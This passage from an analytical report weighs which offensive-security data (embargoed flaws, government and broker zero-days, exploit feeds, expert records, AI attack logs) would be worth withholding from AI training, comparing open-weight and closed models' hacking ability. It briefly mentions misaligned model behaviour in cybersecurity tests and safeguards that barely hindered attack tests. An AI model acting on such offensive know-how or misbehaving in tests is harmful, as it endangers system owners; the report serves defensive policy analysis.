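A filter affects only the models of the company that uses it. If the leading companies removed exploits and others did not, an attacker could switch to an unfiltered open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how much ability the attacker would give up. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. The gap between open-weight and closed models was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

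These models are also cheaper to run than the closed models. At advertised prices, one long attempt at the simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against roughly $85 with the closed models. AISI found that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests.

AISI considers the simulated network result weaker evidence because it is based on fewer of these tests. It also warns that the estimate does not predict how quickly open-weight models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview made in April. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored about the same as Mythos 5 on CyberGym, but this is little evidence of the size of the gap because the best models score close to the maximum. Anthropic has dropped CyberGym from its own tests for that reason.

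A filter would be most useful for open-weight models, because their developers cannot monitor users or withdraw a model after release. But at least one of those developers, Z.ai, deliberately trained its model GLM-5.3 on security tasks, and companies that compete on hacking scores have little reason to remove exploits from their data.

### The case for teaching models to attack

Zhuo and colleagues think these problems make filtering the wrong priority. They argue that a shortage of skilled people protected most organisations for years. An attacker could spend months on one valuable target or run a crude automated attack on thousands, but could not afford to tailor an attack to each. AI agents can do that cheaply. Because attackers can make a profit even if most attempts fail, a developer who filters has to catch nearly everything.

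They want defenders to build strong attacking agents first and use them to find weaknesses. Their plan has three parts:

1. Researchers should write tests that cover every stage of an attack, since current ones leave out stages such as combining several exploits.
2. Developers should train agents through practice instead of giving them fixed procedures to follow.
3. Organisations should keep the attacking agents on isolated, audited networks, and use what they find to train separate agents that only defend.

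Part of this has already happened. In February 2026, Zhuo and colleagues called agents trained in this way underexplored, and the best CyberGym score they listed was 28.9%. GLM-5.3 has since scored almost three times as high after training of this kind. However, Z.ai planned to release the model's weights to everyone, while Zhuo and colleagues wanted to release attacking agents in stages and restrict where they could run.

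The third part may be hard to carry out. Mythos Preview's skills at repairing and exploiting flaws improved together, so it may not be possible to build an agent that can only defend. Isolation can also fail. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

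The best argument for filtering anyway is that it would hinder attackers less capable than the one Zhuo and colleagues assume. Their attacker is a technically sophisticated criminal who can use the best agents and is short mainly of labour, and filtering would hardly trouble that person. But the attackers in Litvak's survey seldom used tools that required much understanding. Such attackers may not know which flaw to look up, or how to tell a real exploit from a fake one, so with a filtered model they would need better questions, longer searches and more attempts. That extra effort matters even on Zhuo and colleagues' own account, since they expect mass attacks to be profitable because failed attempts cost almost nothing.

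For open-weight models, this protection could disappear quickly. One skilled person can retrain a filtered model on Exploit-DB and upload the result for others to use. The protection would last longer in closed models because outsiders cannot change their weights. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer of a closed model could also give trusted users a database of the missing knowledge and cut off anyone who misused it.

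Judging by the biology experiments, filtering out exploits would probably take little computing. Developers might still decide against it if it made their models worse at programming, but nobody seems to have measured that effect in a model trained without published exploits.

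## Embargoed findings and how long they stay secret

A filter can only remove text that a developer could have collected, so it does not affect flaws that people have reported but not yet published. There are probably tens of thousands of these at any time. Withholding them may protect less than it seems to, because most become public within months and other people increasingly find the same flaws before then.

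### Who holds unpublished reports

| Holder | What it has | What usually ends the secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Software vendors and projects | Reports from outsiders, and flaws their own staff found | A fix, though the vendor may never explain what it fixed |
| Bug bounty platforms | Reports about many companies' products and websites | The customer's permission to publish, which may never come |
| Coordinators, such as CERT/CC | Reports they pass on to vendors | A fix or a deadline |
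| AI companies | Flaws their models found, many of which no person has checked | A fix or a deadline, once the company has reported the flaw |
| Governments | Reports that the law requires | The vendor's announcement |

A collection of embargoed findings is worth stealing, but it loses its value quickly. In September 2015 Mozilla, which makes Firefox, announced that an intruder had viewed about 185 private entries in its bug tracker. Of these, 53 described severe flaws, 43 of which Mozilla had already fixed when the intruder saw them. Mozilla believed the intruder had used one of the other ten to attack Firefox users.

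Bug bounty platforms can keep reports secret for much longer, because many of their customers never publish anything. In February 2026 HackerOne, one of the largest platforms, was promoting AI testing agents that it said drew on years of exploit knowledge, and researchers asked whether it had used their reports to build the agents. Its chief executive, Kara Sprague, replied that HackerOne does not train generative AI models on researchers' submissions. That statement doesn't cover the copies held by researchers and customers, who may use them only as their confidentiality terms allow.

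China's 2021 regulations require companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found in a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, that these reports can reach part of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency. An agreement among companies elsewhere to keep embargoed flaws out of training data would not bind a government with its own collection.

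Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products only when they know attackers are exploiting them. Manufacturers must send a first warning within 24 hours and more detail within 72 hours to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. At least one attacker already knows about each of these flaws, though the reports could help another. Google's count of exploited flaws suggests that there are few of them, so they would make a very small training set.

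### Flaws that AI has found

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the best-known count, more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws by May 22. The count covers Anthropic and about 50 partners in its Mythos Preview programme, which were mostly searching their own software. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its systems, 400 of them high or critical. Some of these flaws may never appear on the CVE list, because its rules exclude software that was never publicly available. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join, so roughly 200 could now hold similar findings.

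The ten thousand figure counts what the partners found, and Anthropic does not say how many have since been confirmed or fixed. Such a figure can shrink under review. In Anthropic's separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, the model rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical. By May, reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of them and found that 91% were real but only 62% were high or critical.

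Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the severity ratings that Claude and software maintainers gave the same published findings. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, and the published findings are a small group that may not be typical, but the maintainers know their own software best.

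The latest figures are on Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard, which covers flaws of every severity but only in open-source software. They are therefore not an update of the ten thousand. As of November 2, the dashboard showed:

- 37,966 candidates, meaning every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude models had produced
- 6,376 candidates that outside firms had reviewed, of which they confirmed 6,009
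- 5,087 findings that Anthropic or the firms had reported to maintainers, 3,225 of them without the firms' review
- 629 findings that maintainers had patched.

Nearly 4,500 reported findings had no known patch. About 28,000 more candidates had been neither reviewed by a firm nor reported to anyone, and many of those will turn out to be duplicates or mistakes. Anthropic's reported total fell between October and November, and *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many reported findings were duplicates of the company's own findings.

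Most holders reveal nothing about an embargoed flaw, but Anthropic publishes a hash of many of its findings. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone with a document can compute, but nobody can recover the document from it. When the embargo ends, Anthropic publishes the finding, and outsiders can recompute the hash to confirm that the company has not altered the finding. The published document can include technical details and steps to reproduce the flaw, so Anthropic's dashboard is slowly becoming another public archive. The proof-of-concept file can stay private, though, because Anthropic publishes only its hash.

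AI findings that no person has reviewed may stay secret longest. Anthropic's new 30- and 45-day disclosure deadlines do not apply to them, and Zorz (2026) notes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the company did not say which deadline does.

Other companies' AI findings are harder to count. *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) found 2,290 CVE records from the first ten months of 2026 that named an AI system as the finder, compared with 268 in all of 2025. That is under 3% of the records, but most records don't name any tool, so the real share could be much higher.

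### Estimating the whole stock

According to queueing theory, the average number of flaws under embargo is the rate at which new flaws enter embargo multiplied by the average time they stay there. Similarly, if 10 customers enter a shop every hour and each stays for half an hour, there are 5 customers in the shop on average.

Nobody knows how many reports arrive each month, but the number of new CVE records is a rough substitute. Epoch AI counted 17,223 in November 2026. The table shows how many flaws would be waiting at that rate if every one were embargoed. Two of the waits are deadlines, and the other two are medians that Lbath and colleagues measured. The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors.

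| Wait | Days | Flaws under embargo |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2027 deadline for serious flaws | 30 | 17,200 |
| Chrome's fixes for outside reports, 2026 | 36–45 | 20,700–25,800 |
| The customary deadline | 90 | 51,700 |
| ZDI's reports, yearly medians since 2016 | 96–119 | 55,100–68,300 |

These numbers are only illustrative, and they are too high in some ways and too low in others. Many flaws never have an embargo. Curl's developers handle minor ones in public, and some researchers still publish everything at once. But CVE records also leave out flaws that nobody has reported yet and those in private software. The calculation also needs the average wait, which a few very slow repairs can push well above the median.

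The growth in reports makes the estimate too low. August had 12,252 records, so at the end of that month the same method would have given about 36,800 flaws for a 90-day wait. Flaws under a 90-day embargo at that point would have come out in September, October or November, which together had 49,146 records, so the estimate would have been a quarter too low.

### The chance that a flaw stays unique

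An embargo only works if nobody else finds the flaw. If a fraction *r* of secret flaws are rediscovered each year, and every flaw has the same chance of rediscovery at every moment, the chance that a flaw has not been rediscovered after *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*. At a yearly rate of 20%, about 94.6% of flaws have not been rediscovered after 90 days, 80% after one year, and 64% after two.

The established estimates of the rediscovery rate, *r*, are from 2017. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* put it at 5.7% for a private collection of zero-days. This counts only flaws that somebody else made public, so it misses any that a second person found and kept secret. *Vulnerability Rediscovery*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, used a dataset of more than 2,600 vulnerabilities and concluded that rediscovery was more common than the 1% to 9% reported in earlier studies. A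 rate of 20% is near the top of that paper's range.

Both estimates predate the use of AI to find bugs, and people who handle reports now describe a very different situation. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no rate. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* says to treat any bug found with AI as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs simultaneously, often on the same day. Tom's Hardware reported that Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, complained in May 2026 that duplicate AI reports had made its private security list almost unmanageable.

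Douglas Bagnall, a Samba developer who sees the project's bug reports, wrote in an email that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, are reported more than once (*Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, 2026). This is the nearest thing to a measurement of duplicate reports, but Bagnall was giving an impression and did not say how far apart the duplicates arrive.

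*r* is 33% if a third of flaws are rediscovered within a year, but about 81% if the same third are rediscovered within 90 days.

| Yearly rediscovery rate | Still unique after 30 days | After 90 days | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 99.5% | 98.6% | 94.3% |
| 20% (high estimate from 2017) | 98.2% | 94.6% | 80% |
| 33% (Samba, if duplicates take up to a year) | 96.7% | 90.5% | 67% |
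| 81% (Samba, if duplicates take up to 90 days) | 87.4% | 66.7% | 19% |

At the 2017 rates, cutting an embargo from 90 days to 30 hardly changes the risk of rediscovery. At the highest rate, the same cut reduces the risk from one in three to about one in eight, which is a good argument for the new deadlines. The table does not show how often the second finder is an attacker. Duplicate reports to Samba come from people who chose to report the flaw, so they omit anyone who found it and kept it secret.

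### Easy flaws and hard ones

The formula treats all flaws alike, but some are much easier to find than others. AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, tested this with 95 published flaws that its system had discovered. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva et al., 2026) gave ten inexpensive models the vulnerable code and told them which files to examine, but not what was wrong. A model got credit only if it identified the same mistake, the conditions for an attack and the attack's effect.

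Using several models worked better than repeating one. The best model found 65 of the flaws in four scans for $128, while twelve scans divided among three cheap models found 70 for $66. The ten models together found 85.

When the models also received a short briefing on each program, all ten found 21 of the flaws, and none found 11 others. Most of the 21 were in web applications written in JavaScript or PHP. Nine of the 11 were in programs written in C, the language of much of the internet's basic software.

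Choosing the files for the models removed much of the work of searching a large project, and some of the models may have read about these flaws in training. The test also does not give a yearly rate, because it does not measure how many people are looking for flaws. But it suggests that anyone with a small budget could find many of the flaws that AI has found.

David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, got a much lower success rate with six flaws linked to Mythos Preview, all in C programs. Three models, again given the right file, made three attempts at each flaw and succeeded in only 6 of 54 attempts. Four of those successes were on the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview had exploited. None found the 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw; they usually settled on another plausible mistake in the same file.

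Two of the three models may have been old. One is labeled Claude Opus 4.7 in the paper, but its identifier is date-stamped May 2025, and the identifier for the Chinese model Kimi K2 appears to be from July 2025. GPT-5.5, the newest, made five of the six rediscoveries. The result is therefore better evidence that these flaws are hard to find than that newer models will miss them.

If flaws differ this much, an average rate is misleading. Others may rediscover the easy ones within days, while the hard ones stay secret for much longer than the formula predicts. A holder also has the most reason to protect the hard ones.

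How long embargoed findings stay secret depends on when other people get a model as good as the holder's. Lbath and colleagues note that Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.3 four months after Anthropic's partners received Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's comparison, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview. The comparison measures exploitation, not discovery, but it suggests that a lead in models may last only slightly longer than a 90-day embargo.

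More people are also looking for vulnerabilities. Lbath and colleagues counted 10,326 different finders in CVE records that name one in the first ten months of 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier, and 70% of the credits went to people or groups who had never been credited before.

Keeping a flaw unreported adds to the risk. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic told them. Someone else may have reported these flaws, or a developer may have removed them by accident while rewriting the code. Either way, the information had lost much of its value by the time Anthropic shared it.

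### What the stock is worth to someone training a model

Embargoed flaws do well on two of the four questions for deciding which data is worth withholding, because they are unpublished and usually only a few parties hold each one. They do badly on a third, whether the secret lasts, because a flaw reported today will normally be public before a large pretraining run started today finishes.

Post-training can be faster, especially for AI companies that hold embargoed findings. Anthropic holds thousands of confirmed flaws, with the vulnerable code and instructions for reproducing each one. A company with such a collection could turn it into practice tasks within weeks, while outsiders would have to wait for the fixes. The advantage would probably be small, because outsiders can already build such tasks from thousands of older flaws, and artificial flaws have also improved models.

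Embargoed reports also probably teach nothing that published ones don't, since they are mostly the same kind of document a few months earlier. One reason to think otherwise is that the flaws themselves are changing. Lbath and colleagues found that, in software where the age of the code is known, severe bugs at least ten years old came to light 6 to 11 times as often between July and October 2026 as in 2025. Reports on flaws that experts overlooked for a decade may well be more instructive than those on the average CVE, but everyone can learn from them once they are published.

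Embargoed reports are much more useful to someone who wants to attack a particular target now than to someone training a model. Even GPT-4 could exploit most of the flaws in the test by Fang and colleagues when given descriptions of them. A thief with a collection of embargoed reports could do the same with a stronger model, without training it. Holders therefore have good reason to guard these reports closely while systems remain unpatched, but that reason disappears as owners install the fixes.

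Some of the material about a flaw stays private after the fix. Linux's developers normally release a fix as soon as it is ready and will delay it for at most 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases. But they permanently withhold the original report, the later discussion and any exploit unless the reporter agrees to publish them. The public can see from the repaired code where the mistake was, but may never see how the reporter found it or what they tried before the exploit worked.

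## Private exploits and expert working records that were never meant for publication

People who report a flaw to its vendor usually expect the details to become public eventually. Spy agencies, exploit sellers, security testers, AI companies and operators of industrial equipment also hold material they never intended to publish. Some of it could stay secret for years, which makes it a better candidate for withholding than embargoed reports. Outsiders seldom see this material, so it is harder to judge how much a model would learn from it.

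### Zero-days held by governments and brokers

The best data on secret exploits is still from 2017. A group that RAND calls BUSBY let RAND researchers study more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. The Benton Institute's *Malware Attacks Used by US Government Retain Potency for Many Years* describes the source as a company that sells to governments and other customers, and says some experts thought the US government held about as many zero-days.

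More than half of the flaws were still unknown to the public in March 2016. Exploits lasted an estimated 6.9 years on average after someone first discovered the flaw, with a likely range of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. The researchers found no trait, such as the type of flaw or whether the source code was open, that predicted a long life, though the sample may have been too small to reveal one.

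Flaws that the group bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, perhaps partly because a seller can offer the same flaw to several customers. RAND suggests that a buyer who wants a long-lived exploit may do better to develop it in-house.

These lifetimes are probably too long for popular software today. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) uses "half-day" to mean a zero-day that a buyer should expect to expire early because AI models search the software so heavily. d'Antoine works for Margin Research, an offensive security company. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a similar argument by the cryptographer Matthew Green that agencies relying on hacking tools could run short of exploits if vendors use AI to find and patch flaws continuously, even though encryption is no stronger. Neither source offers a new measurement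 of exploit lifetimes. But Lbath and colleagues found that severe bugs at least ten years old were coming to light much more often in 2026, and a seller's longest-lived exploits depend on bugs like these.

AI can also produce a substitute for a secret collection. Mythos Preview reportedly helped find 271 flaws in Firefox alone (WiredGov, *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, 2026). That is more than RAND's whole collection, although these flaws are not working exploits and many may be minor. BUSBY's developers needed a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a fully working exploit. Mythos Preview took less than an hour to write its first exploit from a Firefox patch, though only for one component of the browser.

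A collection of 200 exploits is small for training, but it may contain techniques that nobody has published. The Hacker News (2026) reports Google's analysis of Coruna, a kit of 23 iPhone exploits that form five complete attacks. The most advanced exploits used non-public techniques and ways past Apple's defences. Apple's newer software stops the kit, but a model could still learn the techniques and apply them to other flaws. A model might also discover some such techniques without help, as Mythos Preview did when it wrote a V8 exploit using an approach that Lee had never seen in public.

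### How the US government decides which flaws to keep

The US government created the Vulnerabilities Equities Process in 2010 to decide whether to disclose a zero-day or keep it for spying, policing or military use. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* sets out the steps in the original charter:

1. The agency that found the flaw describes it to a secretariat and recommends keeping or disclosing it.
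2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. They have five days to explain how either choice would affect their work.
3. If the agencies cannot agree, a review board votes.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency has seven business days to carry it out. If the board keeps the flaw, it reconsiders every year, or sooner if criminals or foreign governments start exploiting it.

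Flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement are exempt from this review, as are some that foreign governments share. Sellers ask for such an agreement when they want to sell the same flaw to other customers. The exemption therefore covers the purchased flaws that other customers are most likely to have already.

Officials have said that the government discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported 39 disclosures in fiscal year 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws that the review board had kept secret in earlier years. The office did not report how many flaws the board kept secret that year. If the 90% figure applied to that year's new submissions, the board kept about three. The total stock could be far larger, since it includes purchases exempt from review and flaws kept from earlier years.

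Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, and Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, argue in *After the Flood* (2026) that the process has to change because AI is now finding so many flaws. A yearly review made sense when an exploit could be expected to last seven years, but it is slow if somebody else may find the same flaw within months.

### Leaks from government and contractor collections

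In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The first release included attacks on firewalls from several companies. Healey concluded in *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that the NSA almost certainly should have told Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet about the flaws.

In April 2017 the group released EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows file sharing. Microsoft had issued a patch a month earlier, but many owners had not installed it. In May somebody used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that encrypted people's files and demanded payment. The Washington Times (2017) reports that WannaCry crippled computers in more than 150 countries and briefly disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Metasploit added an EternalBlue module the same month, so within weeks of its release the NSA's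 secret exploit was available as reviewed and documented public code.

That November the White House promised that the government would guard the flaws it kept as carefully as the military guards its weapons. Contractors that write exploits for governments have to guard them too, and at least one has failed to. Peter Williams was an executive at Trenchant, the hacking-tools division of the defence company L3Harris. According to the Justice Department, over three years he stole at least eight exploit components meant only for the US government and selected allies, and sold them to a Russian broker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days* reports that the broker also paid him for follow-on support and that the thefts cost the company $35 million. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*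 reports that a court sentenced him to seven years and three months in prison and that the US Treasury sanctioned the broker, but neither penalty recovered the exploits.

Coruna may be another American tool that spread. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) quotes press interviews with two former L3Harris employees, who said Trenchant had developed at least part of it. A security specialist quoted in the same post said foreign adversaries and criminals had since used it.

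Governments can reduce these risks by buying exclusive rights, giving fewer people copies, and running exploits from controlled machines instead of distributing the files. International rules are weaker. According to *What Is a Bug Worth?*, 23 governments have signed a 2025 code of practice on commercial hacking tools, but China has not taken part. An agency that trains a model on its exploits would also need to guard the model as closely as the collection, because the model may reproduce the exploits.

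### Commercial exploit packs and paid feeds

Some companies sell exploits so that customers can test their defences. Immunity's CANVAS and Core Security's Impact, both from the early 2000s, were paid counterparts to Metasploit. Immunity advertised hundreds of exploits in CANVAS, and other firms sold add-on packs for it, sometimes with exploits for flaws that had no patch.

VulnCheck sells a newer kind of service that gives customers new exploits and detection rules every week. Peterson says the company's team writes exploits, runs them on targets it has built, creates rules to detect them, and then tries to get past those rules.

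A product with many customers is hard to keep secret. Patrick Fussell of IBM notes that cracked and modified versions of offensive tools have always followed their release. Many exploits in an exploit feed also target flaws that are already public, so a competitor can start from the patch or from free code. The feed saves its customers the work of finding out which code works.

The most useful training material may be an exploit combined with a working target, a detection rule and an attempt to evade that rule. Together these form a ready-made exercise for both attackers and defenders, and public archives seldom contain all four. But VulnCheck's team made these exercises with ordinary tools and expertise, so a well-funded AI company could make its own.

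A seller can vet customers, forbid them to train models on the exploits, and make each copy slightly different to trace leaks. The training ban would be hard to enforce because the seller can rarely tell from a trained model which examples it learned from. Customers might also break the ban unintentionally by pasting an exploit into an AI service that keeps conversations for training. A seller could avoid some of these problems by running the tests itself and giving customers only the results, but customers who need to study an exploit would get less for their money.

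### Records of how experts work

Security testers, companies that investigate break-ins, and individual researchers produce records that they rarely share. These include intrusion logs, reports from red teams (testers who imitate an attacker with the owner's permission), failed attempts, and notes on why someone chose one approach over another. A public archive might hold only the final script from two weeks of work, while the private record would also contain the ideas that failed, the error messages that ruled them out, and the clue that led to the answer.

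Expert working records stay useful longer than exploits because methods of investigating a system change more slowly than its software. Nobody has counted these records, and client confidentiality keeps most of them private, but they sometimes leak. In 2021 a disgruntled partner of Conti, a criminal group that extorted companies by encrypting their files, published the group's training manuals. The next year someone released tens of thousands of its internal messages.

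Some evidence suggests that models lack what these records contain. In a survey of the field, He and colleagues list a shortage of good training data as one of three main open problems, and argue that it is linked to the other two, unreliable tests and weak performance on multi-stage attacks. PentestEval, a benchmark in the survey, divides security testing into 346 tasks. Models did worst at deciding what to do next, and a finished exploit usually doesn't explain such decisions the way an expert's notes do.

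AI can generate a partial replacement for expert working records. *Cyber-Zero* found that when a model wrote a whole attempt in one go, it left out most of the exploration and repair that people do. Having two models act out the attempt restored some of this, but each attempt was limited to 40 exchanges, while a real intrusion can go on for weeks.

Practice is a better substitute for expert records because it produces as many real mistakes as needed. It can also teach judgement. Pen-Strategist, another system in the survey, rewarded a model for its choice of strategy and increased task completion by an average of 47.5%. On AISI's Zero Energy network, OpenAI's models formed and tested their own hypotheses about a network that nobody had written about. They would probably have failed if this kind of work required expert records.

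But nobody was defending Zero Energy. A real company may have analysts who notice an odd login, disconnect a machine and change passwords while the attacker is still inside. Records of real break-ins show what defenders noticed, what they missed and how the intruder reacted. In Irregular's separate test of evasion, GPT-6 Astra did barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol. A single test is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with models having had less to learn from about evasion. Practice environments could eventually include AI defenders, though these may not behave like people who are tired and have incomplete information.

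Records of break-ins in which human defenders responded therefore deserve the most protection, while reports on routine website tests are easy to replace. Companies that hold these records could keep raw logs apart from finished reports, delete the logs once they are no longer needed, and require a client's consent before anyone trains a model on the records. They already have a reason to be careful, since the records may describe flaws that clients have not fixed. However, researchers building defensive AI would lose access to some of the best examples of real attacks.

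These measures cannot protect what experts know. d'Antoine writes that many of the best offensive researchers now work for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI and are training models on knowledge that used to stay in separate organisations. She gives no numbers, and her firm competes for the same people. A confidentiality agreement can stop a new employee from reusing a former employer's exploit, but it can't easily stop them from teaching a model how to approach a difficult target.

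### Fussell's forecast of a move to private groups

In his 2026 forecast for IBM, Fussell predicts that serious offensive work will gradually move to invitation-only chat groups and other small circles whose members expect nobody to collect their messages for AI training. He sees early signs in conference speakers who explain a technique without releasing all the code, and in toolmakers who give their tools to known testers instead of posting them on GitHub.

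He thinks basic teaching material will stay public, but new techniques, combinations of exploits and the most effective tools will increasingly stay within these groups. One reason is that AI has shortened the delay between learning that a technique exists and being able to use it. Attackers once had to read carefully, build a lab and fix their own mistakes, which gave defenders time to prepare.

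Newcomers could no longer find the most valuable knowledge with a web search, and security companies that build detection rules from public research would have to spend more on private partnerships. Fussell expects that, in return, good techniques would work for longer and the gap between professionals and less committed attackers would widen again. Defenders in trusted groups would also get earlier and more detailed information than the public.

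The forecast rests on one experienced practitioner's observations, and the available figures do not show whether it is right. VulnCheck is reviewing more public exploits than ever, but the forecast concerns the best work, a small part of the total. Curl's decision to handle minor reports publicly also shows that some projects are becoming more open.

Private groups attract intruders, as Zardoz did, and now any member can also copy a conversation into an AI assistant. Rules against this would work best in small groups whose members know each other, but such groups would also exclude the most newcomers, including people who might have become good defenders.

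### AI companies' records of successful attacks

Whenever a model breaks into a test system, the model's developer can save a complete record of the attempt, including the failed steps. AI companies do not publish how many of these records they keep, but the supply grows with testing and use. In one Anthropic test, Mythos 5 produced 221 working Firefox exploits in 250 attempts.

Customers may add to an AI company's collection of private exploit work. A researcher who uses a commercial model to find a zero-day has, in effect, shown the work to the company that runs the model. Business contracts often forbid training on such data, but the company may still keep logs to check for misuse. d'Antoine warns that an exploit could lose its value if the seller found it using someone else's tool.

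These records are easier to replace than human ones, at least for a company that already has a strong model. A thousand such records would cost about $168,000, based on the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy. The competitor would need a model that succeeds often enough and whose safeguards do not block the work. Z.ai met the first requirement by having its own models practise. Aspen Digital (2026) argues that open-weight models, and the software that lets them carry out tasks, are approaching parity with Anthropic's closed models. AISI's estimates put the gap at roughly four to seven months in mid-2026.

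Someone with a weaker model would gain more from a stolen collection, because a model that rarely succeeds produces few good attempts to learn from. Training on a few thousand successful trajectories from a leading model could help it succeed often enough to learn from its own attempts.

A company can limit which employees see attack records, store the records separately from ordinary training data, and watch for customers who collect large numbers of them. Its terms can forbid customers to train competing models, although this is difficult to enforce against a company abroad. It also has to protect the model's weights, because anyone who stole them could generate new records. It can also leave the records out of training for its own products, though Opus 5 became much better at writing exploits without training on cyber tasks.

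### Industrial and embedded equipment

Much of the equipment in factories, power stations and hospitals is expensive and hard for an AI developer to obtain. Manufacturers hold its source code and design documents, while operators and contractors know how each site has connected and configured it. No public count of this material exists.

RAND lists buying a device and building a test lab among the things that make an exploit expensive. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, shows why equipment matters. It used four Windows zero-days, but its developers also needed to know how particular Siemens controllers ran the centrifuges. The New York Times reported in 2011 that Israel had tested the program on similar centrifuges at its own nuclear site.

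Knowledge of this equipment can stay useful for decades. RAND calls a flaw "immortal" if it will never be patched because nobody maintains the product any more. Some manufacturers do not accept reports of flaws. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025* (IoT Security Foundation, 2026) found that 59% of the makers of internet-connected consumer devices gave researchers no way to contact them about a flaw. Only 16 of the 68 manufacturers new to the survey had a disclosure policy. Large industrial companies may do better. Siemens, for example, has a dedicated security team and regularly publishes advisories.

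Only some of this material has public substitutes. Manuals are often online, and a determined researcher can buy common controllers second-hand or use a simulator, though a simulator may leave out the odd behaviour that an attacker would exploit. The wiring diagrams and settings of a particular plant have no substitute, but intruders can steal them. *What Is a Bug Worth?* cites a 2024 US government warning that Chinese state hackers had been inside critical infrastructure for "five years or more", which is long enough to copy such documents.

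Much of this information is more useful for attacking one site than for teaching a model general skill. An attacker with a plant's drawings could give them to a capable model. Data from many kinds of equipment might teach a model more, particularly about how an action on a computer affects a physical process, but nobody appears to have tested this publicly.

Operators can forbid contractors to upload drawings to AI services and can give each contractor only the sections they need. Manufacturers can restrict firmware, the software built into a device, to verified owners, but that would also shut out independent researchers, a serious drawback where a manufacturer already ignores reports of flaws. Supervised access is a better compromise. Idaho National Laboratory already tests energy equipment under agreements with manufacturers, so researchers can find flaws without anyone publishing the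 firmware.

### Scoring the five kinds

The scores below are based on the four questions about which data is worth withholding. "E" marks a score that rests mainly on published evidence, and "J" marks a judgement. Evidence is weakest for the third question because, for most of this material, nobody has published a comparison of models trained with and without it.

| Kind of data | Unpublished? | In few hands? | Teaches skill other data do not? | Secret for long enough? |
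|---|---|---|---|---|
| State and broker zero-days | Mostly (E) | Partly, given resale and theft (E) | Some techniques (J) | Yes in 2017 (E), less often now (J) |
| Exploit packs and paid feeds | Partly (E) | No (J) | Little (J) | Seldom (J) |
| Experts' working records | Mostly (E) | Each collection is, but there are many (J) | Probably, where defenders respond (J) | Yes (J) |
| AI companies' attack records | Mostly (J) | Yes, for now (J) | Little for a company with a strong model (E), more for others (J) | Months (E) |
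| Industrial equipment data | Partly (J) | Often (J) | Mostly details of one product or site (J) | Yes (J) |
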